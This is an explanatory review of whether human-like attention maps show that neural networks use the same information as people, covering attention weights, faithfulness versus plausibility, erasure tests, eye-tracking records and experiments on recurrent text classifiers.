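# Whether human-like attention shows that a model uses the same information as people

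## The inference from similar attention to shared information

In psychology, attention is the selection of part of what the senses take in for closer processing. In machine learning, it is a calculation in which a neural network gives each part of its input a number, called an attention weight, and computes an average in which parts with larger weights count for more. The network uses this average in the rest of its computation. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) traces the name to an analogy with how people take in a scene by focusing on different relevant parts at different times.

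An attention map shows how a model's attention weights are spread over the words of a text or the regions of an image, and a human attention map shows where people looked, clicked or marked. For about ten years researchers have measured the similarity between such maps, here called agreement. Many of them take high agreement as a sign that the model relies on the same information as people.

In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) gave people blurred photos and let them sharpen the parts they needed to answer a question. One photo showed a player with a racket. When asked which game was being played, people sharpened the area around the player and the racket. When asked about the type of surface, they sharpened the floor. If a model answers "tennis" to the first question and its attention map also peaks on the racket, one might infer that the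 model recognised the game by the racket, as a person would, and that it would have done worse with the racket hidden.

The temptation is as old as attention maps for images. Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, built a network that captions photos, used its maps to picture what the model "sees", and judged that the maps fitted human intuition. Lai, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks*, went further and took recorded human gaze as the ground truth for which parts of an image are informative. So does *There is More to Attention* (2025), which ranks closeness to human gaze above other tests of an explanation, on the ground that it also gives insight into how the model decides. The habit is common. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review in which 68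 of 181 papers with a quantitative test of a new explanation method scored it by its fit with human judgement, more than used any other criterion. Among the usual reasons for doing so, it lists the belief that a good fit means the model has learned the features people use. (The work itself rejects the criterion, chiefly because it encourages convincing explanations of wrong answers.)

### What an attention weight is

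A single attention step starts from a query $q$, a list of numbers that represents the current state of the computation. In a captioning model, for example, the query depends on the words written so far. Each input $i$ has a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, two further lists of numbers that the network computes from that input. The step compares the query with every key to get a score, turns the scores into weights, and uses the weights to average the values:

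$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad z = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key. The middle formula, the softmax, makes every weight positive and the weights sum to 1, so an input can gain weight only if others lose it. Xu and colleagues computed the scores with a small network instead of a product, but the other two steps are the same in the "soft" version of their model.

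An invented example shows the arithmetic. A model reads the review "pretty dull film" and has to say whether it is negative. For simplicity, each word's value is a single number, with minus for bad and plus for good.

| Word | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pretty | 0 | 0.090 | +0.5 | +0.045 |
| dull | 2 | 0.665 | −2 | −1.330 |
| film | 1 | 0.245 | 0 | 0 |

The output $z$ is the sum of the last column, −1.285. The standard conversion $1/(1+e^{z})$ gives a probability of 0.783 that the review is negative. An attention map of the phrase would be dark on "dull", paler on "film" and faint on "pretty", which most readers would find sensible.

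### Importance, and the difference between plausible and faithful

How much weight an input gets in the average is one matter, and how much the answer depends on that input is another. Importance, in the sense used here, is the change in a model's output when someone removes or alters an input. An erasure test measures it by deleting inputs, or by keeping only some of them. Write $m(x)_j$ for the probability that model $m$ gives to its answer $j$ on the full input $x$. The simplest erasure test, leave-one-out, deletes one input at a time:

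$$\text{leave-one-out}_i = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus x_i)_j$$

Often the interest lies in a group of words. A rationale is the set of words or regions that a person marks as the reason for an answer, and researchers use the same term for a set that a model or an explanation method picks out. For such a set $r$, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human rationales, use two measures:

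$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

A high comprehensiveness score means that the model's confidence in its prediction falls when the rationale is removed. A sufficiency score near zero or below means that the rationale alone is enough to produce the prediction. When a method scores every word instead of selecting a set, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words in turn and average the results.

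In the invented review, deleting "dull" drops the probability from 0.783 to 0.466, so its leave-one-out score is 0.317. Keeping only "dull" raises the probability to 0.881, which gives a sufficiency of about −0.10. Attention and importance agree for "dull", but not for "film", which has almost a quarter of the weight. Deleting "film" raises the probability to 0.846, because "film" has a value of zero and was only diluting the other two words. A reader of the attention map would have wrongly taken "film" for minor evidence in favour of the answer. Weight and importance can therefore differ even in a model with a single step.

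Erasure also has limits. If a photo contains a racket, a net and a marked court, hiding any one of them may not change the model's answer, because the other two still show that the sport is tennis. Leave-one-out would then rate all three as unimportant. Das and colleagues call the smallest necessary region of an image an ill-posed notion for the same reason, since a person can probably still answer a question about an image when random pixels are blacked out. Erasure may also change a model's output simply because the model saw no similarly damaged inputs in training.

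*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) did much to standardize the terms for distinguishing explanations, such as attention maps, that look right from those that are right. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful at all. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because the highlighted punctuation would warn them off bad answers, but the highlights would be unrelated to how the model decided. In a more worrying case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the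 judge relies on reasoning that the model never used.

Jacovi and Goldberg recommend keeping human judgement out of tests of faithfulness, because people can't see whether an explanation matches what happens inside a model, only whether it matches their own expectations. By that standard, agreement with a human attention map measures plausibility. DeYoung and colleagues make the same distinction for agreement with human rationales. Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend treating a map over the input as a claim about which parts matter more to the model, and then testing that claim, for instance by erasure. They point out that such a test assumes the parts contribute independently, which is not true of the racket and the net. They also want faithfulness graded by degree, for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, since a perfectly faithful summary of a complicated process probably does not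 exist.

Later work has kept the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) applies it to attention, arguing that high weights on the words that matter to the meaning are plausible, but that only an intervention can establish that the model depends on them. In *Towards Transparent AI*, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) see the tension between the two as sharper in language models than in older systems, because language models are much larger and more complex. There is also no agreed measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes indirect measures that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

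### The case for the inference

A serious argument still supports the inference from similar maps. The person and the model get the same photo and the same question, and both usually answer correctly. In most photos, only a few parts bear on the question. If the model's map highlights those parts, the obvious explanation is that the model gets its information there. A model that relies on a shortcut, meaning a cue that happened to go with the right answer in training, should often attend to something else, such as the meadow when the question is about the cow.

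There is good evidence for part of this inference. In *GLIMPSE*, Shen (2025) ran erasure tests on Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model (one that takes in images and text and writes text). Shen deleted patches of each photo, most important first, and tracked how likely the model still found its original answer, on a scale from 0 for a fully blurred photo to 1 for the intact one. A lower score means the deleted patches mattered more to the model. Over the first 30 per cent of patches, the average was 0.723 when the model's raw attention set the order, 0.617 with Shen's own saliency map, which estimates importance by combining attention with gradients, and 0.589 with human maps collected by Das and colleagues. The regions that people needed were therefore at least as important to the model as those identified by the best method based on its internals, and the human maps were a better guide to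 importance than the model's own attention weights.

Agreement between model and human attention also depends on the task. Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked two models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, to point to the places they would examine in 4,887 photos, either to find an object or to remember the scene. Zhang compared these points with human fixations, the brief pauses of the eye on one spot. When Qwen searched for an object that was in the photo, its points correlated at 0.73 with the fixations of people doing the same search, but at only 0.15 with those of people trying to remember the scene. When the object was absent, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.19, so the model was doing more than locating the object. Maps built from the attention weights agreed less with human fixations but showed the same pattern. Neither model was specifically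 trained on these fixations. This would be expected if the task itself determines which places are informative, although Zhang cautions that similar behaviour does not make the mechanisms equivalent.

The claim about shortcuts has weaker support. Shen describes a photo of a restroom where the model, asked which sex uses it, wrongly answered that both do. Its saliency map had an unusual focus, covering the sinks and giving too little weight to the urinal. But Shen also reports a photo where people asked about the type of tennis court concentrated on the player, while the model's map highlighted the orange clay and the lines. The model answered correctly, and arguably from better evidence. An image can have enough informative parts that two good observers choose different ones.

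*Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a training experiment. It compares a vision-language model trained on human gaze with one trained on gaze shuffled between examples, so that the fixations belonged to the wrong images. Shuffling reduced agreement with human gaze from 1.04 to 0.01 bits per fixation, but accuracy barely changed, at 55.9 per cent with the real gaze and 55.8 with the shuffled gaze. At least in that setting, the model did not need to attend to where people look to answer equally well. Lai and colleagues had similarly found that closeness to human attention went with better results in picking out the main object of an image and in telling bird species apart, but made little difference in recognising actions on video.

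### The four premises

To get from two similar maps to shared information, four claims have to hold together:

1. The human record marks what people use.
2. The model's map marks what the model uses.
3. The agreement score reflects agreement about this particular input.
4. The same place means the same feature, used in the same way.

Where people look does not always show what information they use. They look at some places for reasons unrelated to the answer. In Zhang's data, people showed a centre bias, a tendency to look at the middle of an image whatever it shows, both when searching and when memorising. The models had that bias only when memorising. People also notice things at the edge of their view without turning their eyes to them, so a record of fixations does not include those things.

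The second premise is doubtful because, as the word "film" showed, an attention weight can be large where importance is small or even negative. Researchers have argued since 2019 over how often this happens in real models. A similar problem arises outside attention. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish information that is present in a network from information that later steps use. For example, a researcher may be able to read an object's category from some layer of a network even though the output does not depend on the category. They propose removing or changing the information and checking whether the later computation changes as predicted. For an attention map that peaks on the racket, a researcher would alter the racket and make the same check.

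The third premise is where a high score can most easily mislead. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, for example, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) trained four captioning models and compared their attention with the gaze of 49 people on 200 photos. One group of participants described the whole scene, and the other said what a person in it was paying attention to. Two models wrote their captions with an LSTM, an older kind of network that works through a text one word at a time. The other two used a transformer, the design behind current language models. The LSTM models reached 81 to 89 per cent of the human ceiling, which is the level of agreement between different people and the most one can expect of a model. The transformers reached 47 to 74 per cent.

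The LSTM models would look far more human than the transformers if agreement with people's maps were the only measure. But their maps were spread widely over the image and hardly changed with the task. The correlation between maps for the two tasks was 0.745 and 0.767 for the LSTM models, compared with 0.658 for people and about 0.35 for the transformers. A map that covers the places where photos usually have something in them will agree fairly well with people's maps whatever the question is, so a model can get such a score without understanding the particular question about the photo.

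Suppose, finally, that the first three premises hold and that both maps mark the racket. A region of an image contains a shape, colours, textures and sometimes writing. The person may recognise the outline of a racket while the model picks up a grid pattern that, in its training photos, mostly came from rackets. The two would then respond differently to a photo of a fence. A model can also misread the right feature. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) describes a case in which the vision-language model PaliGemma concentrated its attention on a single area, more tightly than in about 85 per cent of the dataset, and still denied the presence of a plainly visible collar. An attention map can show where in an image a model took information from, but not which information it took or how it interpreted it.

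### How much a match is worth

Similar attention maps do not establish that a person and a model use the same information, although one would expect similar maps if they did. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) illustrates this with two clocks that behave identically. Knowing that one is digital inside does not justify concluding that the other is too. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) calls the move from measured similarity to an identical process the "ascription fallacy", in reference to claims about Centaur, an AI model that predicts human behaviour. Both works discuss behaviour in general, but their point also applies to attention maps, since two different mechanisms can produce similar maps.

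A match can still count as evidence without being proof. How much it counts depends on how much likelier it is when the information is shared than when it is not. Take an invented case in which a model "passes" if its agreement with people exceeds some threshold. Of the models that share information with people, 80 per cent pass. Of those that do not, 60 per cent pass anyway, perhaps because their maps favour the centre of the image. Before looking at the map, a researcher thinks it equally likely that a given model belongs to either group. If the model passes, Bayes' rule gives:

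$$P(\text{shared} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5} \approx 0.57$$

The match raises the researcher's probability from 50 to 57 per cent. The increase depends on the ratio of the two pass rates, 80 to 60, so a high first rate is not enough to make it large. If only 10 per cent of the models without shared information passed, the same match would raise the probability to 89 per cent. With the invented rates of 80 and 60 per cent, a failure would be more informative than a pass. It would lower the probability from 50 to 33 per cent, because models that do not share information fail twice as often as those that do.

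If a model passes on one photo because its map favours the centre, it will pass on most others for the same reason, so testing it on more photos adds almost no evidence. Ten passes on ten photos would raise the probability of shared information to about 95 per cent if each were a separate draw with the same two rates. A test that such a model tends to fail would be more useful, for instance one that uses only photos where the relevant object is near the edge. To find out how many models pass without sharing information, a researcher also needs models known to rely on something else, such as models trained on photos with a planted false cue.

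## How human attention is recorded and what it shows about people

The first premise is that a human attention map marks the information people use. No instrument records information use directly. An eye tracker records where the eyes point, and the other methods record what people chose to uncover, click or mark. How closely a map reflects the information people used depends on the task they were given and on how researchers turned the raw data into the map.

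### Eye movements on images and in text

An eye tracker produces a list of fixations, each with a position and a duration. To get a map, researchers blur each fixation into a small patch and add the patches up. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, did this for 25 people who sorted photos into six categories. The value of their map at a point $p$ is

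$$M(p) = \sum_f d_f \, K(\lVert p - x_f \rVert)$$

where $x_f$ is the position of fixation $f$, $d_f$ is its duration, and $K$ is a weight that falls from 1 at the fixated point to almost zero at 2 degrees of visual angle, roughly the range of sharp vision. They left out fixations shorter than 180 milliseconds, on the view that such brief stops serve to find one's bearings and not to identify anything. The formula gives a place credit only if the eyes rested on it or right beside it.

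Researchers measure attention in reading word by word, and they can count the time spent on a word in several ways. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) defines most of the usual measures. Suppose someone reading the invented review "pretty dull film" looks at "pretty" for 200 milliseconds, at "dull" for 250 and then another 100, and at "film" for 180, then returns to "dull" for 150 before leaving the sentence.

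| Measure | What it counts | "dull" (ms) | "film" (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fixation duration | The first fixation on the word | 250 | 180 |
| Gaze duration | All fixations on the word before the eyes first leave it | 350 | 180 |
| Go-past time | All time from reaching the word until the eyes move on to its right, including any backtracking | 350 | 330 |
| Total reading time | All fixations on the word | 500 | 180 |
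| Rereading time | Total reading time minus gaze duration | 150 | 0 |

To compare such times with attention weights, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, divide each word's total reading time by the sum for the whole text, so that the shares add up to 1. In the example, "pretty", "dull" and "film" get 0.23, 0.57 and 0.20. With only the same reader's first fixations, the shares would be much more even, at 0.32, 0.40 and 0.29.

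### Asking people to reveal what matters

In other methods, people deliberately pick out the important parts. Annotators mark the words that justify an answer or outline part of a photo, and players of online games such as Clicktionary and ClickMe click the parts that show what an object is. These records contain no stray glances, but they depend on people knowing what they relied on.

The sharpening task of Das and colleagues falls somewhere between looking and marking. They studied human and machine attention in visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about an image, and tried three versions of the task with online workers. In the first, people saw a blurred image and a question, rubbed regions with the mouse to sharpen them, and typed an answer. This version is the closest to ordinary looking, and it produced what they call "exploratory attention", in which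 people lightly sharpened large areas in search of something useful. People also stopped too early. Someone asked to count the players might uncover two, answer "two" and never find the third.

The second version also gave people the correct answer and asked them to sharpen as little as possible while still letting someone else answer. The third version showed them the sharp original as well. A new group of people then tried to answer the questions from the partly sharpened images. They scored 75.2 per cent with images from the first version, 78.7 with the second and 71.2 with the third, against 80.0 with the original images. The published dataset, VQA-HAT, uses the second version and has maps from about 800 workers for 58,475 training and 1,374 validation question-image pairs.

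A score of 78.7 against 80.0 means that the sharpened images held nearly everything other people needed. This is in effect a sufficiency test run on people, so it does not show that every sharpened region was necessary. Without a score for the blurred image alone, nobody can tell how much of the 78.7 came from guesswork and the general look of the scene. The people who made the best maps also knew the answer beforehand and were sharpening the image for someone else. Their maps show what one person thinks another would need, which may differ from what they would have used themselves.

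Das and colleagues then compared the human maps with the attention maps of two neural networks. They reduced every map to a 14-by-14 grid, ranked the cells by attention and correlated the ranks. Their baseline was an older program that predicts where people look in an image when they have no task, and it was not given the question. (Vision scientists also call this program's output a saliency map, although it does not measure importance to a model.)

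| Map compared with the human maps | All human maps | Only human maps without a centre bias |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked Attention Network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention Network, question level | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Baseline that ignores the question | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Another person | 0.623 | – |

The baseline agreed with people almost twice as well as either network did. Much of that agreement came from the middle of the image. An artificial map that was bright only in the centre had a correlation of 0.458 with the human maps and 0.877 with the baseline. When Das and colleagues removed every human map that correlated positively with this centre map, the baseline's correlation with the remaining human maps fell below zero. The better network then scored higher than the baseline, but its correlation of 0.114 was still far from human agreement.

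Those networks answered 58.9 and 62.1 per cent of the questions correctly and came before the transformer-based models that now do this task, so their correlations are not evidence about current systems. Shen's erasure tests on Qwen2.5-VL still used the human maps nine years later.

### Using without looking

Psychologists distinguish overt attention, in which people move their eyes to what they attend to, from covert attention, in which they attend to something without moving their eyes to it. An eye tracker records only overt attention.

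Eye fixations don't capture everything readers take in. On a first pass through a text, readers skip about one word in three, according to *Individual differences in word skipping during reading in English as L2*, and they mostly skip short, common or predictable words. They have often already taken in the words they skip. *Reduced Capacity for Parafoveal Processing (ReCaPP) Leads to Differences in Prediction* notes that vision is sharpest within about 2 degrees of the fixated point, but native readers still pick up spelling, sound and sometimes meaning out to about 5 degrees.

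Researchers can test how much of a word people process before looking directly at it. A computer displays an altered word to the right of the reader's gaze, then swaps in the correct one as the eyes jump across an invisible boundary, when vision is too blurred to notice the change. *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading* reports that readers get through the word faster if the preview was the correct word, and somewhat faster if it only shared letters or sounds with it. Drieghe, Rayner and Pollatsek (2005), in *Eye movements and word skipping during reading revisited*, found that readers skipped a predictable word more often when the preview showed that word than when it showed a similar-looking nonword. They concluded that people can fully recognise a word before their eyes reach it.

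However, some skips are guesses. *Word skipping* argues that readers often make an educated guess about where to look next from incomplete information, and go back or pause for longer if they guess wrong. *Spanish Readers Skip Articles Regardless of Gender and Number Agreement* gives the word's length and its distance from the eyes as the main determinants of skipping. A reader may therefore have read, guessed or missed a word they did not fixate, and a gaze map shows zero in all three cases. In "the film was not dull", many readers would skip "not", even though it reverses the verdict. They would look for longer at a director's long, unfamiliar surname, which has no bearing on the verdict.

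People can also learn a lot from an image while hardly moving their eyes. In *Comparing Object Recognition in Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, van Dyck, Kwitt and colleagues (2021) showed 45 people photos for 150 milliseconds each, long enough for about one fixation, and asked them to choose among 12 categories. The participants chose correctly 90 per cent of the time.

### Looking without using

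People can also look directly at something and fail to report it. Researchers at the Harvard Visual Attention Lab asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for small nodules in lung scans, and in the last scan they inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report the gorilla, but eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it, as *Error and discrepancy in radiology* recounts. A heatmap of those 12 radiologists' gaze would have highlighted the gorilla even though none of them reported it.

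The gorilla is an extreme case because it is irrelevant to finding nodules, but radiologists can also miss things that are relevant. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* gives the example of a guidewire left inside a patient, which a radiologist can easily miss while looking for something else, though it is obvious to one who is checking for it. When a person looks at something and doesn't report it, we also can't tell how far they got in processing it. *Six ways of failing to see* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes six kinds of failure that the everyday phrase "looked but failed to see" covers.

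People also look at things because they don't yet know where the answer is. Brandl and colleagues used webcams to record the gaze of 196 people as they searched short texts in English, Spanish or German for the answer to a question. They tested how well reading times could be used to identify the words that annotators had marked as the answer. Their measure, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen answer word was looked at longer than a randomly chosen other word, so 0.5 is chance level. The averages were about 0.6 for English and Spanish and 0.7 for German.

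Poor webcams explain part of this. A group of volunteers with more accurate recordings reached medians of 0.77 to 0.81 on a subset of the English texts. But gaze was also a less reliable guide to the answer the later the answer came in the text, probably because readers had to go through everything before it and stopped once they had found it. Long gaze was more often a sign of difficulty than of useful information, since people who spent longer on a text were more likely to answer wrongly. The correlation between reading time and accuracy ranged from −0.23 in English to −0.54 in German.

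The marked answers are also an imperfect standard. If the question is where someone was born, the annotation covers only the town's name, but a reader also needs the words "was born in" to know that it is the right town.

### One network and three human records

If the records capture different things, a model's agreement with "human attention" should depend on which record researchers use. Müller and colleagues tested this using the same network throughout. Participants went through 60 photos three times, first sorting them, then sorting them while deliberately looking at the most relevant parts ("gaze-pointing"), and finally outlining the relevant area. The researchers compared these records with Grad-CAM, a saliency map that uses gradients to estimate which regions counted towards a category. The network was a ResNet, an image classifier without attention weights, so the study bears only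 on the human side of the comparison.

Müller and colleagues kept the top 5 per cent of each map and measured what share of that area overlapped. Two random patches of that size would overlap by 0.05 on average.

| Photos | Spontaneous gaze | Gaze-pointing | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouses and windmills | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Offices and dining rooms | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Deserts and wheat fields | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

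For lighthouses and windmills, using people's drawings instead of their spontaneous gaze raised their agreement with the network by a third, although the network had not changed. People also looked at boats and other conspicuous things, but they outlined the building. Deserts have no such obvious target, so some people outlined all the sand and others an arbitrary patch of it, and the overlap with the network was no better than chance. Even the overlap between people's spontaneous gaze and their own drawings was only 0.17 for deserts. Asking people to look deliberately made little difference except for indoor scenes, but they had already seen every photo once by then.

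Müller and colleagues point out that it would be circular to treat the higher agreement as evidence that drawing is the better record, since the agreement is what the comparison is meant to measure. They call for outside criteria, and Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023) supplied one in a follow-up study, *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*. They blacked out everything except the top 5 per cent and asked new participants whether the fragment matched a label such as "lighthouse". Participants made errors on 6.0 per cent of the fragments from gaze-pointing and 7.1 per cent of those from drawings, a difference well within chance. In a harder version, where the wrong label was always a similar kind of scene, the rates were 7.7 and 7.8 per cent.

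So the two records were about equally informative to people, but the network's accuracy differed widely between them. For lighthouses and windmills, the right category was among the network's top five guesses for 80 per cent of the drawn fragments but only 35 per cent of those from gaze. Müller and colleagues think this is probably because gaze fragments come as scattered blobs, which hindered the network but not people.

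The choice of record matters for text too. Brandl and colleagues ranked five ways of explaining a language model by how well they matched people, once using gaze and once using marked answers. Attention weights from the model's first layer tended to do better against gaze. The two rankings still correlated significantly, at 0.52 or more, in 9 of 12 combinations of model and language. Either record is therefore often enough for a rough ordering, but a researcher could make first-layer attention look more human-like by choosing gaze.

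### Photos on which agreement is higher

The choice of photos also affects the result. Van Dyck and colleagues divided each of 420 photos into 16 blocks and checked whether people's average early fixation fell in the same block as the peak of a network's Grad-CAM map. By chance, the two would share a block in 6.25 per cent of the photos. They shared one in 11.67 per cent for a standard ResNet and 17.14 per cent for vNet, a network modelled more closely on the human visual system.

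Agreement was higher for living things, especially people and dogs, and for photos that participants rated as more arousing or more pleasant. It did not vary with how difficult a photo was or with general image properties. Van Dyck and colleagues suspect that faces explain the result for living things, since both people and networks process faces efficiently. That is plausible, but faces also attract people's gaze whatever the task. Both people and networks recognised living things less often than objects, and arousing photos less often than calm ones, so higher agreement did not go with better recognition. A ResNet with more training was 95 per cent correct, compared with 90 per cent for the human participants, but agreed with their early fixations least of all.

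Some of vNet's lead may again come from a preference for the centre of the photo. Almost all the average human fixations fell in the middle blocks, which vNet favoured, while the ResNets favoured the edges. People also tended to look at the side of the photo nearer to where their eyes started. When a photo appeared on the left of the screen, their fixations fell towards its right side, for reasons unrelated to its content.

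### Which record suits which claim

Eye tracking is the right record for claims about where people look and for how long, and in reading it is a good guide to which words cause difficulty. It is less suited to claims about what information people use, because it misses what they take in without looking directly at it and includes places they look only while searching. Marked rationales and drawings suit claims about what people regard as the reason for an answer. Müller and colleagues recommend them where the relevant area is obvious, as with a lighthouse, and prefer eye tracking where it is not, because people's outlines then become arbitrary.

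Sharpened regions can support the stronger claim that a part of the image holds enough information for a person to answer, but only if researchers check this with new people, as Das and colleagues did. The check should include a group that sees only the blurred image.

None of these records alone shows that people used a particular piece of information. To show that, researchers have to change the information and see whether people respond differently, as in reading experiments that swap a word before the reader's eyes reach it. With the photo of the tennis player, they would show one group the photo with the racket hidden and another group the full photo, then compare how often each group says "tennis". This is an erasure test on people, and it has the same limit as one on a model, because other clues in the photo may still suggest tennis when the racket is hidden.

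## Experiments on whether attention weights mark important inputs

The second premise is that a model's attention map shows which information the model uses. Researchers began to test it systematically in 2019, on recurrent text classifiers with a single attention layer. Transformers have since replaced these networks, but the tests still matter because the premise is most likely to hold in networks this simple. Each word gets one weight, and only a simple output step follows the weighted average, so a researcher can change the weights by hand and see whether the answer changes. If a word's weight doesn't match its importance even in these networks, there is no reason to expect a match in larger models.

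A typical classifier in these experiments works in three steps. A bidirectional LSTM reads the text forwards and backwards and computes a list of numbers for each word, called the hidden state $h_t$. The attention layer turns the hidden states into weights $\alpha_t$. The output layer then takes the weighted average of the hidden states and converts it into a probability:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t \,(\theta \cdot h_t)\Big)$$

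Here $\theta$ is a list of learned numbers and $\sigma$ maps the score into the range from 0 to 1. The right-hand form shows that each word adds its weight times $\theta \cdot h_t$ to the score, where $\theta \cdot h_t$ is what its hidden state would contribute if it had all the weight. An attention map displays only the weights. Also, because the LSTM processes the whole text, the hidden state at "film" may carry information about "dull".

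### Correlation with other measures of importance

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should correlate with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested both expectations on ten English datasets, including film reviews, news articles, hospital discharge notes, questions about short stories, and sentence pairs where the model must predict whether one sentence follows from the other.

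One of their two measures of importance was leave-one-out. The other was the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when someone nudges the input at a given word. They held the attention weights fixed while computing it. To compare two rankings of the same $n$ words, they used Kendall's $\tau$:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

$C$ is the number of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. The value is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. A value of 0.4 means that 70 per cent of the pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

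The table gives the average correlation between attention and each measure, or a range where the average differed by class. The last column gives results for a simpler network that replaces the LSTM and computes each hidden state from its own word alone.

| Dataset | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, no context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences from film reviews (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
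| Full film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Posts about baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Discharge notes, diabetes or not | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Stories with two facts to combine (bAbI 2) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

With the LSTM, the correlations between attention weights and other measures of word importance are positive but modest. They are much higher when the model encodes each word separately, even with the same kind of attention layer. Jain and Wallace therefore suspect that the LSTM weakens the correlations by mixing information from all the words before it reaches the attention layer. An attention map then shows the weights on these mixtures as if they were weights on single words.

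### Different weights, same output

To test their second expectation, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights among the hidden states, which they left unchanged. They did this 100 times per text and recorded the median change in output. The change was small for many texts, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. For example, the model gave one film review a 0.01 probability of being positive. The attention map highlighted "waste" in "what a waste of time", but shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

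They then searched for the most different weights $\tilde\alpha$ that would leave the output almost unchanged:

$$\text{maximise } \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\tilde\alpha), \hat{y}(\alpha)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the output probabilities. With two classes it is simply the change in the probability of either one. Jain and Wallace allowed 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of weights are:

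$$\mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \tilde\alpha_t \ln\frac{\tilde\alpha_t}{m_t} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \alpha_t \ln\frac{\alpha_t}{m_t}, \qquad m_t = \frac{\tilde\alpha_t + \alpha_t}{2}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of attention weights is 0 when they are identical and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, when no word has weight in both sets. The search often found weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to that maximum. For the film review, it found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and still gave an output of 0.01.

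The main exception was discharge notes that the model classified as showing diabetes. Shuffling the attention weights for these notes changed the output a lot, and the search found no very different weights that preserved it. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in such notes almost decide the classification, so the model's confidence drops sharply when those words lose their weight.

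Very different attention weights can give the same answer. Suppose two neighbouring hidden states would contribute 2.0 and 1.9 to the score. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the total is 1.99. Reversing the weights lowers it to 1.91 and the probability from 0.880 to 0.871. Jain and Wallace's search would accept a change that small, yet the two attention maps would highlight different words. If the contributions were 2.0 and −1.0, the same reversal would lower the score from 1.7 to −0.7 and the probability from 0.85 to 0.33.

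There is good evidence that real LSTMs resemble the first case. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how closely a text's hidden states point in the same direction, using the average cosine similarity between each state and their mean. It was between 0.43 and 0.77 on their datasets, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for random directions. They then trained LSTMs with a penalty for similar hidden states, which lowered the similarity to 0.24 or less and changed accuracy by under two percentage points on most datasets. Shuffling the attention weights changed the outputs of these networks much more than those of ordinary LSTMs. The attention maps also became more sensible. On Yelp reviews, the share of attention on punctuation fell from 28.6 to 3.1 per cent.

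Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, trace the problem to the training task. Training a network only to classify texts does nothing to keep each hidden state close to its word. They therefore add a training objective that does, for example by penalising the distance between the two or by also training the network to predict masked words. They consider it a good sign when changing the attention weights changes the decision, because fewer sets of weights are then compatible with that decision.

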